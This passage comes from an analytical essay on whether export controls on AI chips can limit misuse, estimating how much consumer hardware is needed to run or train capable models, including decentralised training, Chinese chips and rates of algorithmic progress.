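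Puri measured how many operations and how much memory traffic a V100 needed to generate text, images and speech with small open models. Puri then varied model size, message length and the time available in a simulation to estimate a range of requirements for each campaign. To allow for tasks the simulation left out, such as background research or longer reasoning, Puri multiplied the upper end of each range by ten.

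Much of the compute range for each campaign was within the capacity of a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Neither needs an advanced-chip licence. The capacity of ten V100s, which would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, exceeded the upper bound for every campaign. Many ordinary research and business uses of AI need more compute than that.

The largest version of the simulated Brexit campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens, and lasts at least 15 days. Based on the figures above, a single RTX 5090 running the 32-billion-parameter model would write the posts in about 25 hours. Even at a tenth of its maximum speed, it would finish in about 10 days.

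The comparison with one V100 is less secure because Puri compares arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but not memory capacity. The measurements used 16-bit models, and the simulation allows models of up to 30 billion parameters, which take 60 GB at 16 bits. A V100 has 16 or 32 GB. Ten V100s have more than enough memory, and quantisation would fit the largest model on one 32 GB card, so the omission weakens the claim about single chips but does not affect the main result.

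A more serious limit is that Puri estimated the compute needed to generate the material but didn't test whether it would work. All the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri writes that it is "not totally proven" that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. In one study that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct. Puri relies on a study of Claude 3.5, a large commercial model, and on the fact that several small open models have since overtaken it in a ranking of chatbots. That ranking measures which answers users prefer, not whether an email deceives anyone.

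The simulation also assumes that the attacker already has everything else they need besides compute, such as access to the victim's email system, which may well be harder to get. People ran several of these campaigns before capable language models existed, so producing the text was not the only obstacle.

The result is good evidence that chip controls can't prevent mass-produced fraud and propaganda. We can infer little from it about attacks that require more skill, such as breaking into well-defended computers, where a 30-billion-parameter model might fail.

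### One copy or thousands

One gaming card can run several copies of a model at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of every copy, so extra copies cost no speed until the calculations take as long as the reading. From Erdil's formula, that happens when

*b* = *pC* ÷ 2*B* = (0.5 × 2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 1.79 × 10¹²) ≈ 28.

In theory, an RTX 5090 can run 28 copies of the 32-billion-parameter model at 110 tokens a second each, or about 3,100 tokens a second in total.

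That calculation ignores working memory, so it assumes short texts. If each token takes a quarter of a megabyte, which is typical for a model this size, the 16 GB left on the card holds about 64,000 tokens. A single copy could use all of that, enough for a short novel, while 28 copies would get about 2,300 tokens each, or three to four pages. An agent on a long task has to keep its instructions, files and earlier results in working memory, so the owner has to choose between many copies that can do short jobs and one or two that can do long ones.

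Measured speeds are often lower. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) summarises tests of small desktop machines, which have slower memory than a gaming card. With one user, the fastest machine generated 19.8 tokens a second. With eight requests at once, the best machine generated 40 tokens a second in total, or five per request.

A data centre's advantage over a gaming card lies far more in how many copies of a model it can run than in how fast each copy runs. By the same formula, 20,000 H100s could produce about 300 million tokens a second with this model, 100,000 times as many as the gaming card. But a single copy runs less than twice as fast on an H100 as on the card, because the H100's memory bandwidth is less than twice as high. Withholding data-centre chips therefore limits how many copies an attacker can run far more than it prevents the attacker from running one. Data-centre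 owners are also adding capacity quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Data centres can also speed up a single copy of a model by splitting every layer across several chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. The chips then have to exchange results about four times per layer, or about 320 times per token in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. Each exchange takes a few microseconds inside a server, but between home computers 20 milliseconds apart, the exchanges would add more than six seconds per token. Volunteers would do better to give each computer a block of whole layers, but passing a token through 44 homes would still take almost a second. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 at a useful speed has to put the hardware in one place.

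Small models seem weakest on long tasks. Ellis, who runs a small software company, describes using models of 27 to 35 billion parameters on a workstation card in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026). The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised. They fall into endless loops and make things up, especially when quantised to fit a consumer card. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task in fewer than 1% of attempts.

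Only small open-weight models have this weakness. In Kimi's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 42% on SWE-Marathon, a programming benchmark, ahead of four closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One of the four, Claude Fable 5, switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. An attacker who can afford 44 gaming cards or a few Mac Studios gets much of the ability that models on a single card lack, but can still run only a handful of copies.

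More copies can make up for unreliability when success is easy to recognise. If a model completes a task once in a hundred tries, at an hour per try, one copy needs about four days on average. With a thousand copies running at once, at least one will almost certainly succeed within the first hour. Running many copies helps anyone searching software for vulnerabilities, whether to exploit or repair them, and it favours those with data centres, who can run more copies.

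The shortage of copies protects against some harms more than others. Puri accepts that limits on compute would reduce threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. But someone designing a pathogen might need very little compute, because a single good answer could be enough. Small models are probably at their worst on this task, since biology involves so many obscure facts. An attacker with a larger open-weight model and a few weeks to spare, however, would need only one copy.

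## Training capable models on unregulated hardware

Training a capable model is much harder than running one. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of only a few.

Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six: two to predict the token, and four to work back through the network and calculate how each parameter should change. The number of tokens matters far more. An answer may run to a few hundred tokens, while developers train models on trillions. The total is roughly

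training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 32 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An RTX 5090 performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, if it adds up the results at the higher precision that training usually needs. Suppose its owner gets 35% of that speed in practice. In a year, the card performs

0.35 × 2 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

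Training the 32-billion-parameter model would take about 870 card-years, although a single card can run it at up to 110 tokens a second. Training GPT-4 would take about 9,000 card-years, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 45,000.

It would take 45,000 gaming cards to finish the largest of these runs in a year. The cards would cost about $110 million and draw 26 megawatts, roughly as much power as 20,000 H100s, which would finish the same run in a little over six months. A data centre of gaming cards at that scale would be less efficient than one using H100s and no harder to detect than any other.

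Memory is another obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores precise copies of the weights, the latest adjustments and running averages of earlier ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to 512 GB, the memory of sixteen RTX 5090s, not counting intermediate results.

Individuals can train small models. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, describes training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens as an evening project. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, a set of language tests on which GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, scores 0.257. The run used about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take one gaming card eight months. Vergnes debugged on an RTX 5090 but trained on eight rented B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. The training took 43 hours and cost less than half the price of the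 RTX 5090. Hobbyists who can rent data-centre chips therefore have little reason to train on their own hardware.

### Specialised models

Training a model for one narrow ability can take much less compute. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, which is under 45 card-years. A university department with a hundred gaming cards could do that much arithmetic in less than six months. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that have dangerous capabilities but need little compute among the limits of compute governance. They give specialised military AI as an example and say it probably calls for other policies.

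A US executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Gaming cards would need 45 card-years to reach the lower threshold, instead of 45,000. The order did not forbid training above either threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

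The largest biological models went well past the lower threshold. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters. Training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,000 card-years. Models of that size are trained in data centres, like the leading chatbots, and become available to run on smaller machines only if somebody publishes the weights, as the Arc Institute did.

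Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so that the model would be of little use for work on them. A smaller model trained on those viruses might be more worrying, even though it would fall further below any compute threshold.

Data also limits what a small developer can do. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. More chips are little help without a comparable dataset, and a developer who has the data may not need many. Chip controls therefore have less influence over narrow models like AlphaFold 2 than over general ones. It is hard to judge how much danger narrow models add, because someone still has to make and test a model's designs in a laboratory.

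### Why scattered computers train slowly

General models need far more cards than one owner is likely to have, so people have tried to combine hardware in different places. In data parallelism, the simplest method, each computer has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every step, the computers exchange the adjustments they have calculated, average them and apply the average, so the copies stay identical.

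For a model with 50 billion parameters, the adjustments take up 100 GB at 16 bits each. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, sending them takes

100 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10⁸ = 8,000 seconds,

or more than two hours. Inside a server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, it takes less than a second. Since a training run has tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, the delay is ruinous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Over typical home connections, which upload at about 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years.

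Home computers are also unreliable. Even when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With data parallelism, if one computer stops, all the others have to wait. A company can restart from a saved copy and replace the broken chip, but volunteers may leave every few minutes and never come back. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, conclude that a system for training on such computers has to keep working when some of them leave in the middle of a training step.

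DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, gets round the communication limit by synchronising rarely. Each of *M* sites starts from the same weights *θ*, trains alone for *H* steps and arrives at its own weights *θₘ*. The sites then share only the total change, and average it:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*)

They treat Δ as a single large adjustment and apply it with momentum, so part of the previous adjustment carries over into the next. Then they all continue from the new weights. The original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. At that rate, the two-hour exchange in the example adds an average of 16 seconds per step.

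In DiLoCo, the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so their changes combine less well. This inefficiency grows with the number of sites. According to measurements that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same pattern continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model, but nobody has tested DiLoCo anywhere near that scale.

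Developers can also make each exchange smaller. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 to record its position in the block. That averages 64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter instead of the usual 32, a 146-fold saving. Each site kept what it had not sent and added it to its next change, so that small but persistent adjustments were eventually sent.

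DiLoCo doesn't reduce memory requirements, because every site still has to store the whole model and everything needed to train it. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that takes more than a terabyte. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each computer only a few of the model's layers, so gaming cards can take part. But the computers have to communicate constantly, passing intermediate results forward through the layers and corrections back. The method suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a model's width doubles the data the computers have to send but quadruples the arithmetic they do between transfers.

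### What distributed runs have achieved

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that split a training run between their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The distinction matters here because the companies use only governable compute.

The most advanced published corporate work comes from Google. In the original DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still held up the others at each exchange. In the newer version, a central program merges the changes from whichever sites have reported and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In simulations with eight data centres, the method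 needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Models trained both ways did about equally well on benchmarks, averaging 64.1% and 64.4%.

The evidence that the method tolerates faults comes mostly from simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) models a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop broken chips and continue. The experiments on real hardware used thousands of chips, and the largest ordinary model compared had 9 billion parameters. All the chips were TPUs, Google's own data-centre chips, though training also worked with different generations mixed together.

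A very large training run may not need one very large building, because it can be split across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. But each site in such a run is still a data centre full of AI chips, and companies may not split runs this way for some time. Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites to several gigawatts first.

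Community projects come closer to the kind of training that governments could not control. Three of them show the range of hardware.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | RTX 5090 card-years | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 12 | mostly consumer GPUs |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 27 | up to 112 H100s |
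| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 215 | up to about 160 B200s |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these training runs, and anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join without the organisers' permission. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model on a sample of data, and a blockchain-based scheme rewarded the useful ones. Each exchange used the work of up to 20 participants, and on average 17 of the 24 who were active at the time. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

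Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67% against Llama's 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 81% against 84% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its training used little more than half as much compute, so distributing the training did not obviously waste much. However, the two models were trained on different data, and three years of improvement in training data may account for part of the saving.

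Lidin and colleagues report that the exchanges took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the connection limits they give, which are 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one participant's update is about 2 GB. Within those limits, uploading it would take over two minutes and downloading the updates of 19 others would take ten minutes, so the chips would be busy only about 60% of the time. If the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, the times would be much closer to 70 seconds, but the participant would need a connection of about 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have.

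Covenant-72B is good evidence that people can train models over the internet, but weak evidence that they can train them on unregulated hardware, because it was trained on B200s, which are controlled chips. However, 160 B200s add up to slightly less than half the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented compute.

Pluralis-8B is a better test because most of its hardware was consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and assigned each participant one. They compressed the results passed between stages about a hundredfold, and periodically averaged a small fraction of the weights across copies of the same stage, in the background, to keep the copies in agreement. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster with the same computing power would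 have, and the model improved almost as fast as one trained centrally for comparison.

In absolute terms the network was small. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which works out to 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would match that. At that rate the network would need about 70 years to train GPT-4.

The run was also more centrally controlled than the word "decentralised" suggests. The company behind it, Pluralis Research, ran a server that checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a credential that had to be renewed, so the company could expel anyone. It also ran some of the machines itself. No participant had the full set of weights. If such networks continue to be run this way, a government would at least have an organiser to deal with.

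Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The compute used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because someone would have to supply the chips needed.

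Recent growth in compute also looks slower. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, used eight times as much compute as the late-2024 run INTELLECT-1. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could restore the old pace. But if fivefold a year is the right rate, the networks will continue to train with a thousand times less compute than the frontier.

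How large these networks could grow depends on what motivates people to join. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, equal to what 35,000 RTX 5090s would achieve in practice. A network of that size could do about as much computation in 100 days as GPT-4's training required. People contribute more hardware when they are paid. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that this sum would buy enough AI computing power for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This compares only budgets, because Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train models, and anyone with that much money would do better to build a data centre.

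People with scattered hardware can achieve more by improving a model somebody else has trained than by training their own. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work is producing attempts, which only requires running the model. The attempts can come from a version that is a few updates old, so slow connections matter less. The company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 machines to improve Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training. Even so, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised system for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

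Published weights also make training from scratch on unregulated hardware less important. In 2026, an internet community with about 160 data-centre chips could train a model as good as a leading open-weight model from 2023, but anyone could download much better models for free. Community training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their weights.

### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese-made chips are by far the largest pool of compute for training outside American control, though Beijing could govern it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which the group updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, the whole site would perform

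81,000 × 0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks, and all of Covenant-72B's training in under six hours. Yet Epoch AI estimates that it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

These numbers assume that Huawei's Ascend chips would work together as well as Nvidia's do, which is doubtful. In training, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a fault in one chip or in the software can stop them all. Serving a finished model is easier because small groups of chips answer different users independently, so a failure affects only one group. Chinese chips have therefore progressed further in serving models than in training them. Popular models already run on them, and some training runs are beginning to use them, according to Hugging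 Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

DeepSeek illustrates the difference between training a model and running it. The company's paper on DeepSeek-V3 describes training it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Handling live traffic means answering users' questions, so the statement doesn't mean that DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei's chips.

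The clearest case of training comes from Huawei, which describes in a 2025 paper how it trained Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the formula above, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-4 and more than 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. Huawei has an interest in showing that its chips can do this. It also employs the engineers who know them best, so other companies may find it harder.

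Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. Even if the claim is accurate, the parameter count is a poor measure of the size of the training run, because the compute needed to train a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters and the amount of training data.

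Software is one reason Chinese developers avoid domestic chips for training. Nvidia's programming tools are mature, while Chinese equivalents are buggy, unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will train on domestic ones, at extra cost, when they can't get them. So the shortage of Pangu-like models partly reflects Chinese companies' preferences, not just their abilities. Tighter American controls would probably push more of them to train on Ascends.

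Chip supply is a harder limit. Huawei depends on 5- to 7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes and on scarce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production increases. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

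Smuggled memory would do little to close the gap between Huawei's chip output and Nvidia's. Even if Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to compensate for its older manufacturing processes by stacking circuits on top of each other, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for export controls, similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Both estimates compare Huawei with Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips. That is the right comparison for the race between the US and China, but it is a poor guide to whether China can train a particular model, because a company with 1% of Nvidia's output can still fill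 a data centre the size of Horinger.

Huawei's chips also use more energy than Nvidia's H100s for the same amount of computing. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. A server with H100s, which date from 2022, needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site's electricity supply will roughly double while its computing capacity rises by about three-quarters, so the gap seems likely to widen. This raises costs but is not much of a barrier in China, which adds power stations quickly.

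At least for now, American policy affects China's supply of computing power more than Huawei's progress does. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so three million of them would match the computing power of 37 sites like Horinger.

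Whether Chinese developers release their models' weights may matter more to Sastry and colleagues' argument than whose chips they trained the models on. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all published the weights of strong models. The Chinese government could forbid such releases, but once the weights are public, it has no more control than the US government over the gaming cards and desktop computers that run them.

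## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

One gaming card would take about 9,000 years to train GPT-4 with the methods and data OpenAI used at the time. With better methods and data, developers can train an equally capable model with less compute. The argument's third premise, that capable AI reaches unregulated hardware soon enough to matter, depends largely on how quickly the required compute falls.

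Researchers call it algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from data. They usually state it as a yearly factor, *g*. If a capability takes *C* FLOP to train today, then in *t* years it will take

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ.

At *g* = 10, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP this year takes 10²⁵ next year.

Improving chips and rising spending are easy to confuse with *g*. Chips improve so that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, according to the Epoch AI data used in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). That lowers the price of a FLOP but not the number of FLOP that a capability needs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which makes their best models stronger but doesn't make last year's capabilities cheaper.

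Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. But this is the price customers pay to use a finished model. It falls when chips get cheaper, competitors cut their margins or investors subsidise the service, even if training takes as much compute as before.

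*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. It then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year for better algorithms. This figure is still for running models, so it is only indirect evidence about *g*.

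### Estimates of the yearly factor

The usual historical estimate is that *g* is about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation in which a model's error in predicting text depends on its parameters, training tokens and date. It found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. This estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

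Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got much higher figures for 2023 to 2025. Scher wrote the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI development. The analysis takes each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and measures its ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model had needed. The slope of each line gives a value of *g*.

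The median estimate of *g* was 16. An average weighted towards the lines Scher trusted more was 57, which Scher rounds to 60. Results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, and several lines were based on only two or three models. Scher is also wary of the averages, and guesses that *g* is about 20, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 200.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, beat an older 72-billion-parameter model with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed falls roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run, because it writes much more text before it answers.

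Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and settled on about 10.

| Estimate | Models covered | *g* | Range | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95% interval, recalculated with newer data) | excluded |
| Scher, measured | 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–30,000 for individual scores | gains counted, most of the compute not |
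| Scher, overall judgement | recent and next year | 20 | 2–200 (80% interval) | included |
| Ho, overall judgement | recent | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) | included |

The ranges overlap so much that a single value of *g* could underlie all of them. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that *g* was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He has access to data that outside researchers don't, but he gave no calculation.

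### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues held the error in predicting text fixed, while Scher held benchmark scores fixed. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Both effects make newer models look more capable than they are, which inflates *g*. Prediction error is harder to game, but it misses most of what post-training adds.

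Scher's lines are also sensitive to where they start. If the first company to reach a score wasted a lot of compute, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, even though nobody had improved the methods that much in a week.

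One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a great deal of compute, accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method was unreliable but agreed that 3 was too low for the rate at which others catch up with a leading model.

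The relevant rate for unregulated hardware is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. This can differ from the rate at which leading companies improve their own efficiency, because followers know the capability is possible and can often learn from the model that has it.

Post-training explains part of the difference. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models got about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks. The 2024 estimate ends too early to include this gain. Scher's estimate includes it but mostly leaves out the compute that companies used for post-training. Scher thinks that compute was under 10% of the total for the vast majority of the models.

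Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Some researchers exclude distilled models because the larger model had to be trained first. Scher includes them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

How much distillation helps a small developer depends on who controls the larger model. If the weights are public, the developer can already run the model on its own or rented hardware, so distillation mainly gives it a smaller version. If the model is closed, distillation lets the developer use answers it pays for to train a model whose weights it owns, although the company can cut off its access. Scher's higher figures are more relevant in this case.

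Ho thinks most of the gain comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so *g* = 10 implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between them, and their designs are too similar to explain a gain that large. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use models to write more of it. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Hobbyists can't copy a private dataset the way they can freely copy a published algorithm.

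### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat *g* as the same for everybody. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that it may be much lower for people with little compute. They removed modern improvements from a small language model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimated from other research that the improvements they had not tested would reduce it by less than another factor of ten.

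At small scale, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, the researchers accounted for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

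The conclusion about models trained with about 10²³ FLOP is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸, and less than 10¹⁷ for those with LSTMs. The 2024 paper had also considered whether improvements change how steeply performance rises with scale, but left this out because the data on published models showed little sign of it. Ho now gives the idea considerable weight but doesn't think it explains everything. For instance, capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

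*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what an extreme version would mean. Let *Q* stand for the quality of the available methods and *T* for training compute. The conventional assumption is

capability = *Q* × *T*,

so that better methods help everyone in proportion. The extreme alternative is

capability = min(*Q*, *T*) × *T*.

Here, once *Q* is greater than *T*, further improvements in methods don't help a developer who can't add compute. A small developer's *g* would be 1, so waiting would never help.

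The truth is probably well short of that. A hundred gaming cards perform 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, enough to get nearly all the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer. But later methods may help only at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing. People limited to a hundred cards might look for different ones.

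### How long a small developer has to wait

Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP to train now and a small developer can perform *A*. The capability comes within reach when *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ = *A*. Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *A*) ÷ ln *g*.

If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer has a hundred RTX 5090s for a year, *C* ÷ *A* is about 455. The table gives the wait in years for that developer and two others.

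| *g* | 1 card | 100 cards | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Ho calculates that the gains Gundlach and colleagues found come to 2.23-fold a year at a scale of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the owner of a hundred cards would wait 7.6 years.

The wait depends on the logarithm of the number of cards, so extra hardware shortens it less than one might expect. Ten times as many cards shorten it by ln 10 ÷ ln *g*, which is 2.1 years at *g* = 3 and about seven months at *g* = 60. A control that leaves a developer with a tenth of the chips delays that developer by only the same amount.

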